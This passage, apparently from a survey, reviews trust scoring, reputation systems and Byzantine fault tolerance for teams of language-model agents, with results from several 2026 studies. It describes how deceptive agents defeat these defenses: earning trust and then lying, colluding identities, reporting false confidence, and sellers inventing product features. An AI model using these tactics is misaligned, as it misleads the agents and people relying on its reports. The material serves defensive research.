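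The paper's sample history contains five questions and four peers' answers, but no answer key. The model has to grade these answers itself, so it can identify a good peer only if it knows enough about the earlier questions. In the main test, one peer was always right and the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, for models that saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning and had to name a peer.

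| Model | Picked the reliable peer | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with Epistemic Context Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% |

Four of the five models picked the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the three larger models did so 85% to 92.5% of the time, but the two small ones only 40% to 52.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The small models' lower scores are what one would expect if they could not tell which of the peers' past answers were correct.

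Accuracy gains on MMLU-Pro range from 3 to 13 points. The smaller gains are uncertain because the test had only 90 questions, so GPT-5-mini's gain is just three more correct answers. GPT-5-mini would have scored 98.9% by copying the peer it named, since that peer was always right, but it often gave its own answer instead.

A second version of the test had no deliberate liars. The peers were one strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and three much weaker ones. Under the same conditions, the effect on eight models ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. The two Gemini models benefited little overall, perhaps because the strong peer had no knowledge they lacked.

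### A record for each kind of question

Both methods reduce an agent's record to one overall judgement, which works poorly if the agent is good at one subject and bad at another. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) measured such differences in three small models.

| Peer | School maths | Questions about a text | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.0% | 12.8% | 25.9% | 40.1% |
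| Phi-4-mini | 61.9% | 83.7% | 8.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.0% | 50.9% | 17.7% | 46.9% |

A single score would rank Phi-4-mini first and give it maths and programming questions, at which it is the worst of the three.

Σ-Mem instead weights an agent's past results by their similarity to the current question. It represents each question as a list of numbers φ, scaled to length 1, so that similar questions have similar lists. Each peer has a table of numbers M, which starts at zero. After each question, an outside source reports whether the peer was right (c = 1) or wrong (c = −1), and the system updates the table:

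M ← γM + η c φφᵀ

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old results fade, and η sets the size of each update. The peer's score for a new question is φᵀMφ, which works out as

score = η Σₖ γ^(age of k) × cₖ × (φₖ · φ)²

The score adds up past successes and subtracts past failures, giving more weight to recent results and to results on similar questions. An old result counts for 0.81 of its full weight if the overlap φₖ · φ is 0.9, but only 0.01 if the overlap is 0.1.

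A team can use these scores to choose a peer before anyone answers, or to weight a vote. Feng and colleagues mainly use the record to adjust a central model's internal activations while it judges each peer's answer. They add a second record of which peers tend to be right or wrong together, because agreement between peers that share mistakes is weak evidence. In the main tests, this changed accuracy by −0.3 to +3.1 points.

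On a mixture of maths, document and programming questions, Σ-Mem chose a correct answer 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the central model. Using a single overall score for each peer gave a correct answer 51% of the time, about the same as choosing a peer at random. But when the researchers altered the answers so that one peer was best at nearly everything, the single score reached 75% and Σ-Mem 69% to 77%, which suggests that separate records are worth keeping only if agents have different strengths.

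The results on six unfamiliar test sets support this. Weighting votes by the scores gave about 61% accuracy overall, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary majority vote. With the smallest central model, nearly all of the gain came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which Gemma is right more than twice as often as the other two peers. On MMLU, where the peers are closer in ability, the weighted vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote.

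A stricter approach is to carry no trust across subjects. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent that has earned trust in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. This prevents undeserved trust, but the agent has no useful record each time it enters a new field.

### Where the truth comes from

Credibility scoring can favour one honest agent over four faulty ones because a judge outside the team decides which answers were good. The scores therefore depend on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the accuracy of their best GSM8K team fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two credit shares for a team of five agents.

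When GPT-4o mini judged code, it often gave full reward to programs that did not work, even though it had a reference solution and test functions. Teams that used the resulting scores solved 12% to 16% of 50 problems, whereas a single agent had solved 32% before any discussion. A better judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it might then be simpler to let the judge answer the question.

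Trust scores therefore make most sense when the truth comes out later or only for some answers. For example, if a bus operator published audited ridership figures for a few lines, those figures would show which research agent to believe about the other lines. Feng and colleagues tested partial feedback by revealing the correct answers to between 5% and 100% of the questions, and accuracy rose with the amount of feedback. The feedback always came straight after the answer, so the effect of a long delay remains untested.

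Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gets the signal from a verifier that checks claims against outside evidence after each round of discussion. An agent's trust weight in the next round is

w = 1 / (1 + λH)

where H is the share of its claims that the verifier found false in the previous round, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. If λ is 5, an agent with one false claim in five has its weight cut in half. The defense also switches off any agent whose H exceeds a threshold, with 20% working best, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. The record covers only one question, since every agent returns to full weight when the next one begins.

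Jamshidi tested teams of six agents, built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on general-knowledge questions with planted falsehoods. Trust weights alone raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%, verification alone to 84.4%, and the full defense to 86.7%. The verifier agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of a sample of 1,000 claims. Jamshidi altered a random share of the verifier's verdicts to find out how much its mistakes matter.

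| Verdicts altered | Accuracy | Further adoptions per false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 84.7% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 82.4% | 0.97 |
| 30% | 79.8% | 1.07 |
| 40% | 76.9% | 1.18 |
| No defense | 81.2% | 1.08 |

Jamshidi concludes that the defense tolerates errors of up to 20%, because each false claim then leads to fewer than one further adoption on average and should stop spreading. But at 20%, the defense has lost more than three quarters of its accuracy benefit, and at 30% the team would be more accurate without it. When GPT-4o-mini served as a verifier on Factcheck-Bench, it misjudged about a fifth of the claims, which would leave very little margin.

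Random errors are also relatively harmless because they affect all agents equally, but a verifier that always rejects the same kind of true claim would keep penalizing the agent that makes it. In a separate test, Jamshidi biased the verifier towards accepting false claims. The defense still raised accuracy from 75% to 81% or 82% (the figure differs between two tables). It is unclear why the defense helped so much, since both the trust weights and the decision to switch off an agent depend on the verifier.

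### The first rounds

A new agent has no record, so a system has to choose how much to trust it at first. Jamshidi's defense starts with full trust, so a false claim made in the first round of any question circulates at full weight. A neutral start of 0.5 is more cautious, but it still lets an agent discard its record by returning under a new name.

Zhou and colleagues varied the length of the history and found that even two past questions helped. When three models could also read their peers' reasoning, this short history raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points compared with no history. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents that kept explicit trust records in repeated negotiations identified the adversary within a few games.

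Most real teams would probably need longer, because Zhou and colleagues' reliable peer was always right and the others were always wrong. Suppose instead that one agent is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. After five questions, there is a 64% chance that the better agent has more correct answers, a 21% chance of a tie, and a 14% chance that the worse agent is ahead.

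*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* scores each agent with the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of its true success rate that allows for small samples. For high-stakes decisions, an agent with five correct answers out of five scores 0.57, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 0.79. This keeps agents from gaining too much influence from a few lucky answers, but it also means that a good new agent has little influence at first.

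### When a trusted agent starts to lie

An attacker can answer honestly until its score is high and then plant a falsehood. This does more damage the more closely a team follows its records. Zhou and colleagues tested a sudden change by making the previously reliable peer wrong on the final question and one of the previously unreliable peers right. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, below the 85.6% it scored with no peers. GPT-5-mini, which had relied less on the peer it named, fell less, from 87.8% to 78.9%.

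The damage was worse when every peer gave a wrong answer. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% when it knew nothing of its peers' history, but 35% when it had first named the most trustworthy peer. Having the model work out its own answer before considering it alongside its peers' answers raised accuracy from 35% to 55%. This step also helped DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and it rarely reduced accuracy when the trusted peer was still honest.

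Trust records also respond slowly to an agent that changes. In Σ-Mem, each new question multiplies the weight of earlier results by γ. If an agent has a long, perfect record on one kind of question and then lies every time, its score stays positive until γᵏ falls below one half, where k is the number of lies exposed by feedback. This takes 7 exposed lies if γ is 0.9 and 69 if it is 0.99. A lower γ makes the score react faster but also makes it more sensitive to an honest agent's occasional mistakes.

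Σ-Mem adapted when Feng and colleagues changed which peer was reliable. When they swapped 90% of the eligible answers between strong and weak peers, Σ-Mem raised the smallest central model's accuracy from 46% to 71%. When they swapped half, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points for four of the five central models. An attacker that lies only some of the time could therefore be harder to handle than one that always lies.

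*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed specifically to defend against agents that behave well before they attack. An agent's trust starts at 1 and is then α/(α + β), where α counts safe messages and β counts unsafe ones. Each unsafe message counts many times as much as a safe one, so trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. DynaTrust cuts off an agent whose trust drops below 0.3.

Even so, a long record gives an attacker some protection. If an unsafe message counts ten times as much as a safe one, an agent with 20 safe messages is cut off at its fifth unsafe message, while an agent with 100 is cut off at its 24th. Giving older messages less weight, as Σ-Mem does, would limit how much credit an agent could build up.

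In tests on teams of coding agents, DynaTrust stopped more than 86% of the attacks that the underlying models had not refused. Those attacks were harmful instructions and code, which an auditing model can often recognise by reading the message. A false ridership figure would pass such an audit, and the agent that sent it would keep its high trust score.

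## What do reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks teach?

The trust scores described so far apply to a fixed team, in which every agent keeps its name and a judge or verifier grades the answers. Agents that hire one another over an open network can't rely on stable names or a grader. File-sharing networks had the same problem in the early 2000s. Anyone could join under any name, and some peers (the computers in the network) answered almost every request with a fake file. Researchers developed scoring rules for such networks and for online markets, and these rules carry over to language-model agents with little change. But the rules work best when peers can check what they receive and judge it independently, which agents often cannot do.

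### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, combined all peers' ratings into one score for each peer. Peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. It then divides its trust among the others:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

These shares add up to 1, so a malicious peer gains nothing by giving its friends enormous ratings. One drawback is that a stranger and a peer with a bad record both get zero.

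EigenTrust assumes that peers that supply good files also give honest ratings. A peer's global score is therefore the sum of the shares it receives, each weighted by the global score of the peer that gave it. Since the scores depend on one another, the system computes them in rounds:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p

Here t(k) lists the scores after round k, and C is the table of shares. The list p divides trust among a few peers trusted from the start, such as the network's designers, and a is the fraction of all trust that returns to them each round. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

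Suppose A is trusted from the start and a is 0.2. A has had good results from B and mixed ones from C, so it gives B a 0.8 share of its trust and C a 0.2 share. B trusts only A, and C trusts only B.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Final | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

In round 2, for example, A receives 0.8 × 0.64 from B and 0.2 as the trusted peer, or 0.71 in total.

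Suppose C creates a second identity, D, and the two rate only each other. If a were zero, trust that reached the pair would never leave, and they would eventually hold all the trust in the network. With a at 0.2, they end up with 0.33 between them, still four times C's earlier score. A closed group's total is the trust that flows in from outside each round, divided by a, so colluders need some honest peers to trust them.

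In simulations where colluders made up 40% of the network and served only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers' mistakes alone made 5% of downloads fake. Colluders did better when they also served some authentic files. In a network with 20 colluders and 53 honest peers, the share of downloads that were fake peaked at 28%, when half of the colluders' files were authentic. When some colluders served only authentic files and passed their reputation to accomplices that served only fakes, the group needed about 400 authentic uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every colluder served both.

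### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimated how likely an agent's next outcome is to be good. After r good and s bad outcomes, the estimate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Every agent starts at 0.5, as if it already had one good outcome and one bad one. A research agent that has reported seven correct ridership figures and one wrong one scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.80. With 70 correct and 10 wrong, it would score 0.87, because the starting assumption matters less as evidence accumulates. The method is named after the beta distribution, which also describes how uncertain the estimate is.

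The system can also discount a report according to the reporter's own record. If the agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one reports the same record for a third agent, those eight outcomes count as only about two and a half. The third agent then scores 0.71 instead of 0.80.

### Four attacks and what it costs to stop them

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. The fraud combined two of the four attacks described in this literature: collusion between raters, and good behaviour followed by betrayal. The other two are false identities and returning under a new name.

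One person can run many identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a network without a central authority cannot prevent this, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. A trusted agency could certify identities, but then everyone would depend on it. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making newcomers solve a puzzle that a computer cannot solve. This would be useless for agents, since it would keep out the honest ones too. A deposit would suit them better, although a rich attacker could afford it more easily than a small honest developer.

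An agent can erase a bad record by returning under a new name. In the beta system, newcomers start at 0.5, so this improves the score of any agent that has fallen below that. EigenTrust removes the incentive by starting newcomers at zero, unless they are among the peers trusted from the start. But peers with a score of zero would get no requests and could not earn trust, so EigenTrust sends them 10% of downloads. An attacker with thousands of identities can fill this group, serve one fake file under each name, and crowd out honest newcomers.

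EigenTrust defends against colluding raters by relying on peers that are trusted from the start. These peers therefore have lasting influence, and the defense weakens if one of them joins the colluders. The defense also depends on who calculates the scores. In the version of EigenTrust where several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, a group of colluders can influence the results if it makes up more than 40% of the network.

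It is harder to stop a peer that earns trust and then abuses it, especially if it does so rarely. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests. Under the beta system, that peer would score 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail offer a forgetting factor, which gives old outcomes less weight over time. Σ-Mem does the same and has the same drawback. With a factor of 0.9, a single honest mistake lowers a perfect long-term record from 0.92 to 0.83. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on cheap items and then cheat on an expensive one. For agents, someone would have to decide in advance how much each claim matters.

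### What changes when the peers are language models

A developer can copy an agent at almost no cost, which makes false identities a bigger problem. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) spreads reputation through a network much as EigenTrust does, but separately by topic, so an agent's standing in finance adds little to its standing in medicine. Paid work counts three times as much as ordinary interactions. The system gives less weight to links between agents that seem to share an owner, based on signs such as common access keys or payment addresses.

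In a test with 50 agents, 78% of the top five search results came from the right field. Under four attacks, the figure stayed between 74% and 80%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because a malicious finance agent still counts as a correct result for a finance query. More reassuringly, two malicious agents with a combined 148 outgoing links ranked only 39th and 42nd. But the attackers controlled at most five agents, so the test does not show what would happen if someone created thousands.

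A developer can also replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares agent networks to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. If a reliable agent and one that overstates its abilities publish the same description, developers gain nothing from reliability and stop investing in it. Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" that would attach evidence to each claim of ability, test agents on tasks with known answers, and discard old evidence when the model changes. Honest developers would therefore have to earn trust again after every update, but a dishonest developer could avoid this by hiding the update, which only further tests would reveal.

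Mittal proves that honest and boastful agents can become distinguishable if an agent loses more than it gains by keeping up a false claim. In a simulation, average reliability rose from about 0.65 to 0.92 once the losses exceeded the gains. The simulation contained no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability values, so it illustrates the theory without testing it.

Ratings from agents, like repeated claims, may be worth less than the same number of independent ones. Jøsang and Ismail's beta system assumes that ratings are independent. If ten agents run on the same model and all approve the same false figure, the system records ten good outcomes and gives the agent that produced the figure a score of 0.92. If those ten approvals amount to one judgement, the score should be 0.67. Counting one rating per model would be safer, but it would discard real evidence when the agents had checked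 different sources, and outsiders often can't tell which model an agent runs on.

The biggest difference is that a peer could usually tell whether a downloaded file was authentic, whereas an agent that reads "12,000 riders a day" may never find out that the figure is wrong. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with this problem. Language-model sellers wrote product listings, and the platform saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. Even when told to be honest, sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model.

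Lowering a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints punishes honest sellers for mistaken ones. It also goes too easy on highly rated sellers if buyers examine their claims less carefully. Yang and colleagues therefore use the penalty

c (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ lies just above the rate of mistaken complaints, so honest sellers normally lose nothing. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same excess complaints.

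This rule gave consumers the best results of the policies Yang and colleagues compared, with all four models tested. However, the researchers assumed, rather than measured, how much less carefully buyers examine trusted sellers. The sellers became more honest only when a drop in their rating triggered a note asking them to reconsider what they had done. The rule also depends on readers eventually noticing a falsehood.

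### First-hand evidence and hearsay

An agent can avoid some of these problems by relying mainly on its own experience. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a "watchdog" that judges incoming messages and keeps a beta record for every sender. The agent can also ask others for their records, but gives them less weight than its own. It accepts a report if it already trusts the witness or if the report is close enough to its own opinion, allowing for the uncertainty in both.

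When agents check witnesses' reports against their own experience, it is harder for colluders to ruin an honest agent's reputation. But if a malicious agent tells the truth to one colleague and lies to another, the second colleague's warning will contradict the first one's experience. The first may then reject the warning and trust the second less.

The researchers tested the system on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with some agents instructed to give misleading reasoning.

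| Honest agents | Adversarial agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

With three adversaries among five agents, the reputation system brought the team back to about the level of one agent working alone, which scored 82% to 84% on the same questions, depending on the prompt. The watchdogs used the same model as the agents and, like ARGUS's corrector, probably relied on what that model already knew. The main comparison is between runs with and without the whole reputation system, so it does not show whether the hearsay helped.

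Hearsay between language models may also contain too few warnings. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* that agents in simulated social dilemmas preferred to pass on positive gossip. Similarly, in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the October 2026 study of repeated negotiations, agents reported much less negative evidence about a saboteur than positive evidence about honest parties. In one of the study's two settings, honest parties had beta scores of 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. The saboteur still had the lowest score in about nine out of ten assessments, so ranking the agents exposed it, but a fixed cut-off such as DynaTrust's 0.3 would usually have missed it.

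### From knowing whom to trust to acting on it

In those negotiations, five parties had to settle five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same parties played 20 games and carried only their trust scores from one game to the next. Some received the scores with a short definition, while others also received guidance on using them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often they reached a deal in the setting where one honest party bargained hard and the other three were more flexible.

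| Trust information | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Random scores, with guidance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Beta scores, no guidance | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| Beta scores, with guidance | 68.5% | 46.0% |

Without guidance, the beta scores did not help Grok agents reach agreement, but with guidance they raised agreement by 23 percentage points. The guidance helped by changing how agents used the scores. Agreement was still 66.0% when the researchers gave Grok agents the guidance with scores formed in the unguided games. Gemini gained almost nothing from the guidance. Reaching a deal is a different task from rejecting a false claim, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

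Some agents drew the wrong conclusion from accurate scores. In one game, an agent correctly expected a distrusted party, the saboteur, to reject a deal, and concluded that the deal would fail regardless of the agent's own vote. But the other four parties could have passed the deal without the saboteur.

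## What does Byzantine fault tolerance guarantee when the nodes are language models?

Reputation systems try to work out which agents deserve trust. Byzantine fault tolerance, an older branch of computer science, instead gives the honest nodes in a network a procedure that works no matter which nodes are faulty, as long as at most f of the n nodes are. A node with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers.

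Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees that all honest nodes end up with the same value, but that value may be false. The guarantee holds only if those nodes follow the procedure exactly, and language models often don't. Several recent systems for language-model agents borrow ideas from Byzantine fault tolerance, but their protection comes mostly from the agents' ability to check an answer themselves.

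### Why three nodes cannot cope with one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. They showed that without signed messages, n generals can reach agreement despite f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four nodes can therefore tolerate one traitor, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

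The problem reduces to one node sending a value to the others. Every honest receiver must end up with the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent. Suppose the research agent in the bus-line team sends a ridership figure to the analyst and the writer, who then tell each other what they received. One of the three is malicious.

| Situation | Research agent tells the analyst | Writer tells the analyst |
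|---|---|---|
| The writer is malicious, and the research agent sent 1,200 to both | 1,200 | "It sent me 12,000" |
| The research agent is malicious, and sent 1,200 to the analyst and 12,000 to the writer | 1,200 | "It sent me 12,000" |

The analyst receives the same messages whether the writer or the research agent is malicious, so it has to use the same figure in both cases. If the writer is malicious, that figure has to be 1,200, because the honest research agent sent it. By the same reasoning, a writer that received 12,000 directly from the research agent has to use 12,000. When the research agent is malicious, the two honest agents therefore end up with different figures.

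Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers has the figure it got directly and two relayed ones, and takes the majority. If the research agent is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver has two correct figures and one false one. If the research agent is malicious, all three receivers are honest and relay what they got, so they all hold the same three figures, and any fixed rule, such as taking the median, gives them the same result.

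The argument extends to larger groups. If six nodes could cope with two traitors, three nodes could cope with one by each simulating two of the six, because a single traitor would control only two simulated nodes. Three nodes can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two. Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help either, as Lamport and colleagues showed with generals who only had to attack within ten minutes of one another.

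Their procedure takes nine messages to settle one sender's value among four nodes with one traitor, but 156 among seven nodes with up to two traitors. For language-model agents, these messages would take little compute, because ordinary software can relay and count the values without calling a model.

Signed messages remove the lower limit on the number of honest nodes. The writer can no longer forge a figure from the research agent, and a research agent that signs two different figures can be caught when the receivers compare them. A shared log that every agent reads has a similar effect because it prevents an agent from telling other agents different things. Many agent frameworks already work this way, so the 3f + 1 limit is often not their main problem.

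### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose the research agent misreads the table and sends 12,000 to everyone. It has followed the procedure, so it counts as honest, and the second condition requires all the other agents to use 12,000. A malicious agent that tells everyone the same lie gets the same result.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing. An agent that needs to free up disk space misunderstands a directory name and orders the deletion of a database's only restore points. A consensus protocol would carry out that order on every machine.

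Lamport and colleagues also wanted to keep a few traitors from making the generals adopt a bad plan, but did not try to define "bad." They suggested that the generals vote, so that a few traitors could change the outcome only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad." That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a question of fact, because if honest agents are evenly divided over whether there are 1,200 or 12,000 riders, half of them are wrong.

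A vote can therefore give the wrong answer even when a group satisfies the 3f + 1 bound. Suppose seven agents vote on a question with two possible answers, where each honest agent is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If all seven are honest, the majority is right 97% of the time. If two are malicious and always vote for the wrong answer, at least four of the five honest agents have to be right, which happens 74% of the time. The honest agents can still all agree on the result of the vote, but that result is right less often than a single honest agent's answer.

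### Language models often fail to agree at all

The classical results assume that honest nodes execute their algorithm exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) used language models as nodes and gave them only a goal. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, the agents proposed a number, explained their choice and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

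With no malicious agent present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Yet the task is trivial for ordinary software. If every agent announced its starting number and then switched to the lowest one announced, they would agree almost immediately.

Warning the agents about possible attackers made agreement less likely. With no malicious agents present, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention them and in 59.1% when they did. Success fell further when one to four malicious agents joined eight honest ones. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the honest agents rarely stopped on different or invalid numbers. A team of agents that failed this way would more often give no answer than a corrupted one.

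A simple filter can restore agreement. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of malicious ones. Before each honest agent read the proposals, software removed the B highest and B lowest, where B was the number of malicious agents. With one malicious agent among five, if the reports are 1,150, 1,200, 1,200, 1,250 and 12,000 riders, removing the highest and lowest leaves 1,200, 1,200 and 1,250.

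By the 3f + 1 bound, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven malicious ones. Without the filter, agreement often failed well below that limit, and allowing more rounds did not reliably help. With it, the agents agreed in nearly all runs. The filter also worked when the researchers set it for more attackers than there were. In ten runs per condition, they always removed six values from each end:

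| Malicious agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter probably helped even without malicious agents because it left each agent with only two or three numbers to choose from.

The filter also kept working with more malicious agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that this doesn't contradict the theory, because exceeding the bound means that some attack can succeed against any procedure, but the bound doesn't predict how often a particular attack will succeed. Their malicious agents pushed towards 0 or 50, and the filter is designed to remove extreme values. An attacker that stayed within the range of the honest proposals might get past it.

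### Six faulty agents out of seven

Trimming works on numbers because software can sort them, but a system needs a score to sort written answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses each agent's confidence as that score. Its method, CP-WBFT, first lets each agent adopt a more confident neighbour's answer. The system then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

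CP-WBFT can measure an agent's confidence in two ways. The agent can state a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, or a small classifier can estimate from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. On separate test questions, this classifier was correct about 85% of the time for school maths and 93% to 95% of the time for a safety task.

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT tolerated six faulty agents out of seven, whereas the classical bound is two. With the classifier and a fully connected network, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both tasks.

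The "faulty" agents in these tests were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. The good agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the six others on the older Llama 3 8B. Each task had ten questions, chosen so that the stronger model did well and the weaker one badly. The starting accuracy of 14.3% is one in seven, so only one agent was right on each question, presumably the stronger one. The classifier picked it out every time, but with only ten questions per task, its true success rate could still be around 70%.

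In the version with stated confidence, the good agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six faulty ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. On the maths questions, the seven agents in the fully connected network were right 70% of the time on average before they communicated. Even if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the six "faulty" agents must have averaged at least about 65%.

These results don't refute the 3f + 1 bound, because the tests posed a different problem. A general in the original problem can learn the commander's order only from messages, so a lie about it may be impossible to detect. A maths question contains everything an agent needs to solve it, so the strong agent in these tests could have ignored the other agents and still answered correctly.

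The tests also didn't require the agents to agree. When the seven agents formed a chain, the selected answer was right on all ten questions, but on average only three of the seven agents held it at the end. The selected answer came from a final count over all the agents, and a trusted party outside the group has to do that count.

Most importantly, CP-WBFT relies on honest confidence scores, but a Byzantine agent can report any score. If three agents are 0.9 confident that the line carries 1,200 riders and a malicious one claims to be certain of 12,000, all three will switch to 12,000 in the first step. The classifier would be harder to fool, but it needs access to each model's activations, which the owner of a malicious agent could withhold or fake.

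Honest confidence scores can also mislead. In the safety task, agents had to recognise that questions such as how to kill someone in a video game are harmless. Using stated confidence, the fully connected group chose the right response for only three of the ten questions. When a weak model was at the centre of a star network, average accuracy fell from 17% to 4%.

### Letting the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the sender's confidence with the receiver's own assessment. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, begins with every agent answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. Each round then has four steps:

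1. Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each receiver solves the problem again and scores the answers it received.
3. It finds the answers that scored below its own and drops up to F of the worst.
4. It revises its answer after reading the rest, or keeps it if none seems better.

F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any reliable agent may have. Every agent may ignore F neighbours, so the network needs enough links to keep information flowing. Lee and colleagues therefore require an (F + 1)-robust graph. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group.

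In an (F + 1)-robust graph, every agent keeps at least one neighbour after filtering, and at least one agent's answers can still reach all the other agents, directly or through intermediaries. Seven fully connected agents form a 4-robust graph, so F can be 3. Two teams joined by a single link form a graph that is at most 1-robust, so the method could not safely drop anyone.

With seven agents, the classical bound allows only two faults. Self-Anchored Consensus can use F = 3 because its guarantee is weaker. The method ensures that an agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but not that the agents will agree or that the scores are right.

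With n agents and T rounds, the method makes n(1 + 2T) model calls. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two in every round, one to score all the answers it received and one to revise its own. With seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answered once. Denser networks add no calls, but they make the prompts longer.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven agents, usually four strong honest ones, two weak honest ones and one adversary. The adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives average accuracy before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

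| Test | Strong model | Questions | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 30 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
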